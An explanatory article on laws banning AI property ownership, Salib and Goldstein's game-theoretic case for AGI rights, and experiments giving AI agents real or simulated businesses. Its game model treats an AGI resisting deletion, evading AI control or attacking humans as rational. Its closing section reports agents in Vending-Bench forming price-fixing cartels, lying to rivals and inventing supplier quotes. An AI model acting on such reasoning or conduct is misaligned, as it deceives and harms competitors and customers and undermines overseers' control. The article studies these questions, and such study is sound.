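Missouri's bill is similar. At the hearing, the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that unclear definitions would invite lawsuits and discourage investment, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). In Oklahoma, the sponsor told Public Radio Tulsa that an AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that a ban would stop companies from blaming AI for car crashes. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that he may bring the idea back. A Kentucky legislator plans a bill for 2027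 to stop people from escaping criminal responsibility because they used AI, according to Buczek's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (2026).

The enacted laws change very little for now. AI Frontiers notes that AI systems already have no rights under American law, and that the bans mainly stop judges from recognising any. Several of the newer bills also declare that AI is not conscious, which a legislature has no way of knowing. A ban on AI owning property doesn't need that declaration, because companies can own property without being conscious.

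Liebman objects that the laws make little sense in legal theory. Under the standard view, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, human or not. The sponsor of Utah's law described it as limiting personhood to human beings, yet corporations remain legal persons there. This is a fair criticism of the sponsor's description but a weak objection to the law itself, because legislators can have a practical reason to grant personhood to companies but not to AI, such as wanting a human being behind every owner.

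### What a ban leaves untouched

If Ohio's bill became law and the tea shop were in Columbus, nothing would change for the agent that had let $60,000 build up in a wallet. The money already belonged to the shop, and the agent could still move it.

The Ohio bill would stop the law from recognising an AI as an entity capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property. But software that holds the private key to a wallet could still control the money in it without legal recognition.

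A ban on AI ownership does little to prevent accumulation, since a balance can rise without anyone claiming that the AI owns it. An agent that had developed an aim of its own and was hiding money would also be unlikely to care who had legal title.

A ban denies an AI the help of the courts. The agent couldn't sue a supplier who kept its money without sending the tea, register land in its own name, or object when the shop's owner emptied its account. This matters most for assets such as land and shares, where ownership depends on a register, and least for crypto, which anyone with the key can spend.

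Dearnaley concedes much of this. He admits that forbidding an AI to own money doesn't help if a company can own the money while the AI administers it. He considers also barring AI systems from being company officers or shareholders, but three friends could still found a charity and tell its AI systems to do good however the systems saw fit. He has no solution and isn't sure one exists.

His interim rule would have AI systems act as fiduciaries, owing the owner a duty of loyalty as a trustee does. Another difficulty with this rule is that something that can't bear legal duties can't owe a duty of loyalty. In practice, developers would have to train the agent to behave like a trustee, and the law would have to hold a human responsible when it didn't. Even a perfectly loyal agent would offer little protection if its owner had told it to spend the money however it liked.

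Ohio's rule for assigning assets could also cause disputes. A California company might have developed the tea agent, while the shop deployed it and a third firm operated the servers. All three could claim to be "responsible" for it. A court would surely return the $60,000 the shop had paid in. The answer would be less obvious if the agent had earned the money by selling designs nobody had asked for. A clearer rule would give such money to the agent's principal unless a contract provided otherwise.

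### Whether an AI needs something to lose

AI Frontiers argues that a complete ban on AI ownership is premature because an AI that owns nothing can't pay a fine. An advanced agent with goals of its own would need money or computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these might give it a reason to obey the law. A judge could also bar a lawbreaking AI from using computing power. The full argument for AI property goes well beyond fines, but this part most directly challenges a ban.

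*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, similarly treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can divide up to solve particular problems. For example, a society could create an "individual" that courts can sanction when an AI makes contracts.

The same disagreement reached the newspapers in June 2026, when the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the "non-human corporations" that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had proposed. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes the exchange. Harari warned that there would be no human to hold accountable when something went wrong, and that prison means nothing to a machine. Milei replied that personhood would make AI systems easier to govern, because authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them.

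Defenders of a ban answer that the authorities can fine the human owner instead. Ohio's bill takes this approach. The Institute for Family Studies suggests that where an AI acts with some independence, courts could borrow from cases about animals, in which an owner can be made to pay for a dog's bite even though the dog owns nothing.

The owner will also usually have more money to pay with. Suppose the tea agent sells mislabelled tea and customers with allergies suffer $40,000 in harm. If only the agent is liable and it owns $3,000, the customers can recover at most $3,000. They can claim against all of the shop's assets, and perhaps its insurance, if the shop is liable. Scherer suggested in 2016 that an AI with its own assets would be an obvious source of compensation, but that only helps if the AI is well funded or the victims can also sue its owner.

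Fining the AI is also hard to combine with limiting what it may hold. Suppose an illegal scheme earns an agent $10,000 and the authorities catch one in four such schemes. The fine has to exceed $40,000 to make the scheme unprofitable on average. If the agent started with $3,000, it could lose at most $13,000, including the proceeds, so the scheme would still be profitable on average. To be able to pay a fine large enough to deter it, the agent would need more than $30,000 of its own beforehand, which a limit on its holdings might not allow.

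Losing money also might not deter an AI. Brakel doubts that it would work the way a fine works on a person, but thinks nobody yet knows. It could work only if the agent had goals that outlasted its current task, needed the money for them, and expected to be caught. Even then, fining one copy might matter little if other copies could keep pursuing the same goal. AI Frontiers agrees that the overall effect is unclear and that today's language models probably shouldn't have personhood, so the dispute is mostly about more advanced agents.

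An agent may cause harm even though nobody was careless, and an ordinary negligence claim against its owner would then fail. Legislators can deal with this by imposing strict liability, which makes the owner pay regardless of fault. Ohio's bill comes close by making the owner or user responsible for "any direct or indirect harm", but it doesn't specify which of them pays first. The Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* complains that such sweeping liability, together with the ban on AI ownership of digital assets, could stifle experiments with smart contracts.

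Compensating victims is harder when the agent's owner is bankrupt or can't be found. Suing her is then useless, but a court may still be able to seize the agent's money without first deciding that the agent owned it. The issuer of a stablecoin can freeze the tokens, and compulsory insurance could pay the victims. So compensation rarely depends on letting an AI own property. But ownership might give an AI more reason to obey the law, since it could keep its lawful earnings. Defenders of a ban don't have a good substitute for that incentive, though this is also the part of the case for ownership with the least evidence.

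### Narrower and temporary bans

AI Frontiers suggests that legislators ban AI systems only from specific activities, such as voting or accessing bank accounts or the stock market. It accepts that legal rights could help a rogue AI accumulate wealth, although a sufficiently powerful one might do so without them. But a narrower ban can be stricter in some cases. Read literally, a ban on access to bank accounts would stop the tea shop's agent from operating, while Ohio's much broader bill would let it continue. Legislators would have to distinguish accounts that an AI owns from accounts it uses for someone else.

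AI Frontiers also warns that bans are difficult to undo and could lead people to mistreat AI systems that turn out to be conscious. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who has already called on Idaho to repeal its ban because the ban conflicts with the legal status of companies operated through AI. But a legislature can repeal a one-sentence ban with a short bill. Taking property back from AI systems would be much harder, because they could pay lawyers to fight for it in court.

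This is a good reason to begin with a ban, but not to make it permanent. Dearnaley's version would end once people had good evidence that AI systems were trustworthy, but Idaho's and Utah's laws have no such test. A state could come closer to his version by letting its ban expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it.

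## The view that AI systems should hold property under legal duties

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, make the fullest case for letting AI systems own property. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that a capable AI without rights has little to lose by attacking humans, whereas one that owns things and trades with people has a good reason to remain peaceful.

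Salib and Goldstein would give such an AI three rights that companies already have, which are to make contracts, to hold property, and to bring tort claims (lawsuits over harms such as theft or damage). In the 2026 Virginia Law Review version, they call political rights "probably superfluous". Their case doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve anything, because the rights are meant to protect humans.

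The proposal applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), not to the tea shop's agent. AGI here means AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans. The AGI would also have to be able to anticipate what others will do and be somewhat misaligned, so that its goals differ from what people want.

### Why each side might strike first

Suppose a company owns an AGI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40%. The company would rather have one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the law lets it delete or retrain the AGI because the AGI is its property. The AGI can't achieve its goals if that happens, so it has a reason to resist. But the police and perhaps the army would side with the company, so an AGI that resisted at all would have a reason to disable humans in general.

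Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between "humans" and "AIs". Each side can attack the other or ignore it, and higher numbers are better:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If humans don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

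The model shows what rights could achieve if the situation is this bad, but it isn't evidence that it will be. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, such as an "assurance game", in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects the other to keep it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Punishment alone doesn't help in this model, because an AGI that already expects to be deleted has no reason to fear a fine. A right not to be deleted might help a little. If it moved 1,500 points from humans to AIs whenever humans exploited AIs that obeyed, the AIs would get more by obeying (1,500) than by fighting (1,000). Humans would still get more by exploiting the obedient AIs (3,500) than by leaving them alone (3,000).

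However, this result is fragile. If the payoff for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works. The AIs need at least 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile, which leaves humans with less than 3,000. Humans also give something up for as long as they honour the right, so the AIs would have reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring it.

### What trade changes

A contract between humans and an AGI can leave both sides better off. The AGI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could use for its own goals. It would need property rights so that its owner couldn't take the payment, and tort rights so that nobody could make it work for nothing by threatening to smash its servers. The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to fight, because no court would be left to enforce it if one side destroyed the other.

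In the model, each honest deal is worth 3 points to each side, and a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 but ends the game. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more by trading than it could have by attacking. If neither side knows which deal will be the last, both have a reason to keep trading.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives less weight to later gains, and suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of deals required. This is too optimistic. If each deal has a chance q of being the last, a side can expect only 3/q points from all its trading, however patient it is. That total exceeds 5,000 only if q is below 0.06%, which at one deal a day is about a 20% chance each year that trade will end.

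The 20% figure comes from payoffs that are only illustrative, but the problem arises with any payoffs. An AGI that expects a newer model to replace it next year has little future trade to lose, and AI companies replace their models often.

Mutual attack remains a stable outcome after humans grant the rights, because attacking is still each side's best move if it expects the other to attack. The rights add a second stable outcome, in which both sides trade, but each side will trade only if it trusts the other to do the same.

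There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment in Israel, people randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these studies are about humans, who can't copy themselves or work a thousand times faster than their neighbours, so they support the argument about AI systems only by analogy.

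### Whether humans would have anything to sell

Trade keeps the peace only while people have something the AGI wants. Salib and Goldstein use the economic idea of comparative advantage to argue that people still would. Suppose a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost work.

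An AGI that cared most about finding prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better itself, so that it could use all its chips to find primes. This arrangement works if the AGI is short of chips, since people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people use up energy it wants, and it may do better without them.

In episode 44 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, the host Daniel Filan pressed Salib on this point. Comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to live on. For example, an AGI might pay people only $2 a day to look after servers. It might also take the AGI longer to explain the job than to do it, for instance if the server racks were so delicate that a cleaner had to know which parts to avoid and which broom to use on the rest.

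Salib agreed that both could happen. He said it mattered a great deal that neither side could foresee an end to profitable trade. This is much weaker than requiring trade to last forever, but it makes peace depend partly on the AGI's ignorance. An AGI that is good at forecasting might learn when people will stop being useful to it, even if people don't.

Filan also asked what happens if people can't check what they are buying. An AGI could sell them a vaccine that works well for five years and then kills them. Salib replied that the law already deals with hidden defects, because the time limit for a lawsuit often starts only when the buyer discovers the harm or reasonably could have. That is a good answer for a defect like a leaking roof but a poor one for the vaccine, since the buyers might be dead or the AGI might by then be too powerful to sue.

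### The terms of a peaceful deal

War destroys resources, so two rivals can often find a way to divide them that both prefer to fighting. Salib and Goldstein adapt an example from Christopher Blattman, who studies conflict. Suppose a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each can then expect half of the remaining 80%, or 40%. Any split that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both than fighting.

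They don't work out the example for a stronger AI, but the arithmetic is the same. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning and war destroys only 5%, the AI can expect 90% of the remaining 95%, which is 85.5%. Humans can expect 9.5%. A bargain still exists, because a peaceful deal saves the 5% that war would destroy, but its terms are far worse for humans:

| AI's chance of winning | Share war destroys | AI can expect from war | Humans can expect from war | Humans' share in a peaceful deal |
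|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 5% | 85.5% | 9.5% | 9.5–14.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1–2% |

The change from one row to the next can itself cause a war. Suppose humans are in the first row now and expect to be in the second in ten years. They can expect 40% if they fight now, but at most 14.5% from a peaceful deal later. The AI may foresee this and attack before they do.

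Filan raised a version of this objection and added that trade could speed up the shift by making the AI stronger. Salib thought people should be "medium worried" about it. He agreed that if both sides knew a war was coming on a certain date, they would have reason to start it now. But he pointed out that countries usually keep trading even when one could easily overpower the other. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources, for example, but it buys Guatemala's coffee instead.

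Economic growth could also make waiting worthwhile. A 14.5% share would be worth as much as 40% is today if total resources grew to about 2.8 times their present level, and a 9.5% share would be if they grew to about 4.2 times. That growth would take roughly 11 to 15 years at 10% a year, or 34 to 49 years at 3%. So trade is most likely to prevent conflict if it makes everyone richer faster than it makes the AI stronger.

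### Whether property would make an AI more dangerous

An AI with property could accumulate money and spend it on becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein take this worry seriously, and answer it by sorting AI systems into three levels of power:

- **Low power:** Humans can reliably control the AI. Their example, written in early 2025, is GPT-4, which people could switch off at once.
- **Moderate power:** The AI could do great harm and might escape human control, but it would run a real risk in a war and could gain from trade.
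- **High power:** The AI could overpower humanity at little cost and needs nothing from people.

They argue that rights make no difference to a high-power AI, which would do as it liked regardless. With rights, a low-power AI would gain money but remain under control. Rights therefore matter mainly for AIs of moderate power. In the model, these AIs would almost certainly attack if they had no rights, so granting them rights would at worst delay the war.

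A delay could still make the war worse. Salib and Goldstein say that rights would increase the risk if three conditions all held:

1. The AI has moderate power when it receives the rights.
2. It can use them to become meaningfully more powerful.
3. It gains so much power that it would lose little by attacking and has nothing left to gain from trade.

The first condition describes exactly the AIs for which they propose rights. The second also seems easy to meet, because an AI that earns money can rent more servers. Their reassurance therefore depends mostly on the third, which they consider hard to meet. An AI would have to win without destroying much of what it wanted, and have no use for human work.

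But rights can harm humans long before an AI reaches that point. In the second row of the table, the AI still has something to lose from war, so it doesn't meet the third condition. Yet if its trading profits moved it from the first row to the second, humans' best peaceful share would fall from 60% to 14.5%. Most people would count this as a very bad result, even if no war followed.

Their argument about low-power AIs also depends partly on how they define "low-power". They concede that rights could increase the risk from an AI that needs only some extra resources to become a threat. But they say such an AI probably isn't low-power, because it could also get those resources by persuading people to help it or by copying itself across the internet. A regulator would not know which category an AI belonged to, and if an AI could become dangerous with $10 million, it matters a great deal whether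 it can legally earn that much.

The claim that war is nearly certain without rights is also open to question. Developers might watch a misaligned AI closely and block anything dangerous it tried to do, an approach researchers call AI control. Salib told Filan that this counts as an attack in the model if the owner uses it to make the AI do only what the owner wants. Control makes sense when the owner is very sure of winning, but otherwise it gives the AI a reason to find a way around it. So the less confident people are in control, the stronger they will find the argument for rights.

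### The duties, compared with a cap on wealth

Salib and Goldstein would make an AI's rights conditional on certain duties. They suggest that an AI should have to:

- get human oversight before improving its own capabilities;
- avoid buying weapons or political influence;
- disclose information to regulators and log what it uses computing power for;
- cooperate with monitoring, and share copies of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

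They would also deny AIs a general right to privacy or to copy themselves without oversight. Another possible rule would stop AIs from getting better at certain jobs that people still do best, so that people still have labor to sell.

The rights are supposed to make these duties enforceable. A court could fine an AI that owned money, or bar it from certain kinds of business, much as a dishonest lawyer can lose a licence. Courts usually base damages on the harm done, but an AI that buys weapons may harm nobody at first. Salib and Goldstein would therefore base the penalty on how far the violation helped the AI towards a level of power that nobody could govern. They admit that penalties could be so harsh that the AI would no longer benefit from trade.

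Nothing on their list limits how much an AI may own. An AI could hold $10 billion as long as it didn't spend the money on forbidden things. A plain cap on wealth would work quite differently:

| | Duties on how an AI uses money | Cap on an AI's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| What a regulator checks | What the AI bought and why | How much it holds |
| Main difficulty | The same purchase can be harmless or dangerous | Some assets are hard to find or value |
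| Effect on the AI's reason to trade | Small, unless it wants what is forbidden | Large at the cap, unless it can spend freely |
| If the AI decides to break the rules | It may have billions to spend | It starts with no more than the cap |

Computing power is the hardest case for the duties. The AGI that likes prime numbers could rent 10,000 chips for the permitted purpose of looking for primes, then use them to train a better version of itself, which the duties forbid. The regulator would have to rely on the AGI's logs or find an independent way to check what the chips were doing. Another difficulty is that political influence is hard to define. An AI that employed 50,000 people in one region would have influence there even if it never gave money to a politician.

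A cap is easier to check than an AI's intentions, and it limits the damage if the regulator misjudges them. But a strict cap weakens the argument for giving the AI property. An AI at the cap gains nothing from another deal if it can't keep or use the payment, so the promise of future trade gives it less reason to stay peaceful.

A balance cap would weaken this incentive less if the AI could still spend freely. The prime-number AGI could earn money and spend it on computing time every day without building up a fortune. But it would have no owner to receive any money above the cap, and confiscating that money would look much like the expropriation the rights are meant to prevent. The AGI could instead stop taking paid work until it had spent some of its money on permitted things.

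Legal duties and caps would probably work better together. The duties would cover dangerous purchases that an AI could afford within the cap, and the cap would limit how much it could spend in secret.

Humans could also try to keep up with an AI's power instead of only limiting it. Salib and Goldstein point out that an emergency off switch could help deter an attack even if it worked only some of the time. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips, which would hurt AIs much more than people. In the example of the divided resources, the AI would lose more in a war under either measure, so humans could get better terms.

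### Assadi's argument from precedent

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi also wants AIs to own property. He expects AIs with property to be reluctant to seize humans' property, because each would worry that its own might be seized next. This argument doesn't depend on AIs needing human workers.

His main example is Alaska, which he estimates has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take this wealth, and they would easily win a civil war over it. He thinks they don't mainly because it would destroy trust in property everywhere else. He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized factories and crops and economic activity collapsed.

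The argument requires many AIs with some reason to distrust one another. Their interest in a general rule against seizing property would then protect even a human who owned shares but did no work. The argument would also apply to an AI with a strange goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It could earn money and buy paperclips, which might serve that goal better than a risky revolution.

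Assadi also argues that if AIs could keep their wages, a developer would have a stronger reason to work out how to give them the goals it wants, because it would recover its training costs only from AIs that chose to pay it back. This is plausible, but an AI could pay its developer faithfully and still be dangerous to everyone else.

He accepts that the argument from precedent would fail if one AI quickly became far more capable than everyone else, since it would have no other AI to fear. This scenario, which AI researchers call a fast takeoff, might happen if AI systems improved their own software in an accelerating loop. In the model he uses, this depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Improvement speeds up if r is above 1 and tapers off if it is below 1.

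Based on recent AI progress, Assadi thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that r is above 1. But past progress also relied on more chips and data, which would be hard to add quickly during a fast takeoff, so he puts the chance of such an explosion at 5–10%. This is a personal judgement based on data he calls extremely noisy.

The argument would also fail if AIs could coordinate perfectly, because they could take everything from humans and reliably agree not to rob one another. He expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly, because they could still hide information from each other and have trouble making binding promises. Sharing their weights would help less than it might seem, because nobody can simply read a neural network's intentions from its weights.

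A simpler danger is that AIs might adopt the rule that only AIs can own property. They could recognise who was human without perfect coordination. Assadi replies that slow progress would mix humans and AIs in the same organisations, which would make the division between them an unnatural basis for property rights. He also thinks that denying AIs rights makes that division more obvious, and compares the danger to slave revolts.

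One of Assadi's own examples suggests that seizures can stop at such a line. In the 1830s the United States took the Cherokees' land and sent them to Oklahoma, despite its treaties with them. Assadi argues that this hurt the United States because other tribes became less willing to trust its offers. But that distrust came from people who expected to be the next victims, not from white landowners afraid for their own property. AIs might be as confident as those landowners that the seizures would not reach them.

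His comparison with Amazon has a similar weakness. He notes that Amazon doesn't take ice cream from a man selling it on a beach, despite being far better organised than he is, but a court would punish Amazon if it did. The precedent argument becomes less convincing as AIs depend less on human-run courts, and is least convincing once AIs could ignore those courts.

### Which AI owns the money

A property right needs an owner that a court can identify. Filan asked whether "one AI" would be a set of weights, the weights together with the software around them, or each separate conversation with the model. If the tea agent signed a contract in the morning and 50 copies of it were running by evening, it would be unclear which of them owed the supplier money.

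Salib thought lawyers should choose whatever unit worked best in practice. A unit would work better if its parts had similar goals, could communicate, and were easy to track. He noted that the law once treated a household's property as belonging to the father, and that companies enter contracts even though thousands of people make their decisions.

Another problem is that AIs gain abilities gradually during training, so an AI might qualify for rights partway through and object to further training that would change its goals. Salib had not considered this before the interview. He said it might limit how capable AIs could become through training, and that this might be a good thing.

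Yonathan Arbel, Salib and Goldstein have proposed a more familiar kind of owner called the "A-corp", which is a company that humans own and AIs run. It resembles the company in Delaware's draft bill. If the tea shop became an A-corp, a supplier could sue the company without finding out which copy of the agent had placed the order. A regulator could also check one company's balance instead of trying to track every copy.

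Setting up an A-corp is a much smaller step than letting AIs own property, and is compatible with most laws that deny them ownership. But it gives the AI less to lose. If a court took $20,000 from the company, the loss would fall on its human shareholders. It would affect the AI only if the AI had a use for the money, for example to pay for its servers. An owner could also set up several A-corps, so the company form alone would not reliably limit how much one AI controls.

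### Capital that an agent can forfeit

An AI may also do more damage than it can pay for. Filan suggested that a newly released AI might have to buy liability insurance from its developer, which would give the developer a reason to make it safe. Salib pointed out that if the developer were the only permitted insurer, it could charge an enormous price for the AI's freedom. If the AI could choose another insurer, it would pay less, but the developer would have less reason to make it safe.

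Salib also suggested that AIs might not need bankruptcy protection. A court could make an AI pay off a large debt from its earnings over years. This would work only if the AI kept earning, which it might not do if newer models took its customers.

Another option is to require an agent to put up capital in advance and forfeit it if it breaks the rules. If a violation earns the agent G, and the authorities catch it with probability p and take back the proceeds, the deposit F must satisfy:

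F > G × (1 − p) / p

Better audits reduce the capital an agent needs. In the earlier example of a $10,000 scheme, the minimum deposit falls from $30,000 to $10,000 if the authorities catch half of such schemes instead of a quarter, and to $2,500 if they catch four in five.

A deposit held by a bank or court, where the agent can't spend it, would remove much of the conflict between fining an agent and capping its wealth. The agent could have $30,000 at stake while controlling only $3,000. A deposit large enough to deter the agent might still be too small to compensate its victims, so the agent would need insurance as well.

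The owners of today's agents would probably have to provide the deposit, which would give them a good reason to supervise the agents. Only the kind of AI that Salib and Goldstein have in mind would need to provide its own deposit.

### Who would build such an AI, and when it would get its rights

Companies spend billions on AI because they expect to own the result. Filan doubted that they would continue if an AGI could leave and work for itself. Salib suggested that the AGI could owe its developer perhaps 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors had received 100 times their money. This would work like a tax on the AGI's trade, so some deals would no longer be worthwhile. Without such a scheme, companies might stop building AIs that qualify for rights, or move to a country that didn't grant those rights. Filan noted that people who are afraid of AI might welcome it if companies stopped building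 such AIs.

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant the rights too early than too late. They think an early grant would show AIs that humans intended to cooperate, before any AI was strong enough to attack. They would still wait until AIs could use the rights to their benefit, much as the law usually refuses to enforce children's contracts. When they wrote, they thought AI systems still made too many foolish bargains.

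They recognise that the rights might be hard to withdraw, but expect people to unite behind withdrawing them if an AI did something frightening, such as trying and failing to take over. People may well unite after a violent attack, but an AI that grew rich slowly and legally might never provoke that reaction.

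## How agents have done when given money to run

Limits on how much money an agent may hold matter most if agents can make a profit. Since 2025, several companies have tested this by giving an agent a sum of money and a shop or trading account to run. The agents have often done well in simulations, but most have lost money when the money was real.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

*Project Vend*, from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office as a shop for about a month in the spring of 2025. The model, nicknamed "Claudius", chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the office's messaging system. It could also search the web, keep notes and send emails. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how well AI can run businesses. Andon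 Labs employees restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

Anthropic left the starting sum blank in the instructions it published. According to Ground News' *Here's What Happened when AI Was Put in Charge*, the shop lost nearly 20% of its value over the month.

Claudius lost money mainly because it was too obliging. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave Anthropic staff 25% off even though they were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to the discounts but brought them back within days. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

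The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, took over the shop and expanded it to New York and London. The models had a proper web browser, a customer database and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure, which required it to look up the cost and delivery time before quoting a price. A second agent, a "chief executive" called Seymour Cash, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and miscalculated the shortfall by about $60. IntuitionLabs'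 *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that Anthropic introduced the new models, tools and instructions together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

The profits also depended on people. Claudius couldn't pay for anything itself, so a human checked every purchase. Staff stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. Some tungsten cubes became profitable after Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave them. It also helped that the customers were colleagues who had grown tired of trying to trick the shop.

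Andon Labs' business was small. By August 2025, it had seven machines in the offices of AI companies, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) put their total sales at just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine, before subtracting the cost of the goods.

### Outside the office

In late 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try to break an AI agent in their newsroom. The agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that the reporters persuaded it to give away all its stock, and it went bankrupt. The reporters were trying to ruin it, so this is poor evidence of what ordinary customers would do, though an online tea shop would attract some people who behave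 like the reporters.

Andon Labs' largest test with real money is a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market, which opened in April 2026. The agent in charge, Luna, runs on Claude models. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, a company credit card, internet access and instructions to make a profit. Luna picked the stock and interviewed about 20 job applicants by video call. Andon Labs signed the lease, formally employs the workers and can overrule Luna's decisions.

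After five months, a little over $60,000 was left. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that the shop had taken in about $20,000. Anthropic had billed Andon Labs about $20,000 for the AI alone. The shop was selling one book for $48 that normally costs $25.

The shop has probably lost more than $40,000. If Luna started with $100,000, took in $20,000 from customers and has $60,000 left, it has spent about $60,000. Five months of rent at $7,500 a month comes to $37,500. If the $20,000 for AI also came out of this money, only $2,500 would be left for wages, all the stock and a security system, which isn't believable. So Andon Labs is probably paying some of these costs separately.

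New shops run by people often lose money in their first months too, and five months is too short to judge Luna a failure. But the AI bill was about as large as the shop's entire revenue, so the shop would only have roughly broken even if the rent, staff and goods had been free.

Andon Labs also leased a café in Stockholm and gave it, along with a budget, to an agent called Mona, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* puts the café's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor, somewhat under $5,000, and mentions a loss on one event. The sales figure doesn't show whether the café makes a profit.

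### A simulated year with a vending machine

Agents have done much better in Vending-Bench, a simulation that Andon Labs published in February 2025. An agent runs a vending machine business by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the original version, some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed, according to Steel.dev's *Specialized agent benchmark*. A human who tried it finished with $844.

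Vending-Bench 2, the current version, starts each agent with $500 and lasts a simulated year. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Before February 2026, the best score was $5,478. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached $8,017, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a short summary of Anthropic's own report on the model. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182, according to the Japanese site TechFeed.

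Progress has been uneven. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, the model it replaced. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted supplier prices about twice those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and often left its vending machine mostly empty. So the better agents make money much as a competent human shopkeeper would, by bargaining, keeping the shelves full and avoiding scams.

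Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could end the year with about $63,000. Opus 5's balance is about 18% of that. By that estimate, the simulated machine can turn $500 into 126 times as much when run well. Few real investments return that much, which is why the agents' percentage returns look so high.

### Lying and price-fixing

Some agents also made money dishonestly. The clearest examples come from Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run competing vending machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. They know their rivals are AI systems but not which models they are, because each agent goes by a human pseudonym.

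Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Opus 4.8 avoided most of the deception but still fixed prices. In one run it agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, started every cartel in the five Arena runs that Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports. Early in one run it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later it considered a pricing agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization". In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

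Opus 5 invented quotes from rival suppliers to get better prices, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also made and broke 11 price truces across all the runs, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six Arena runs. It once identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

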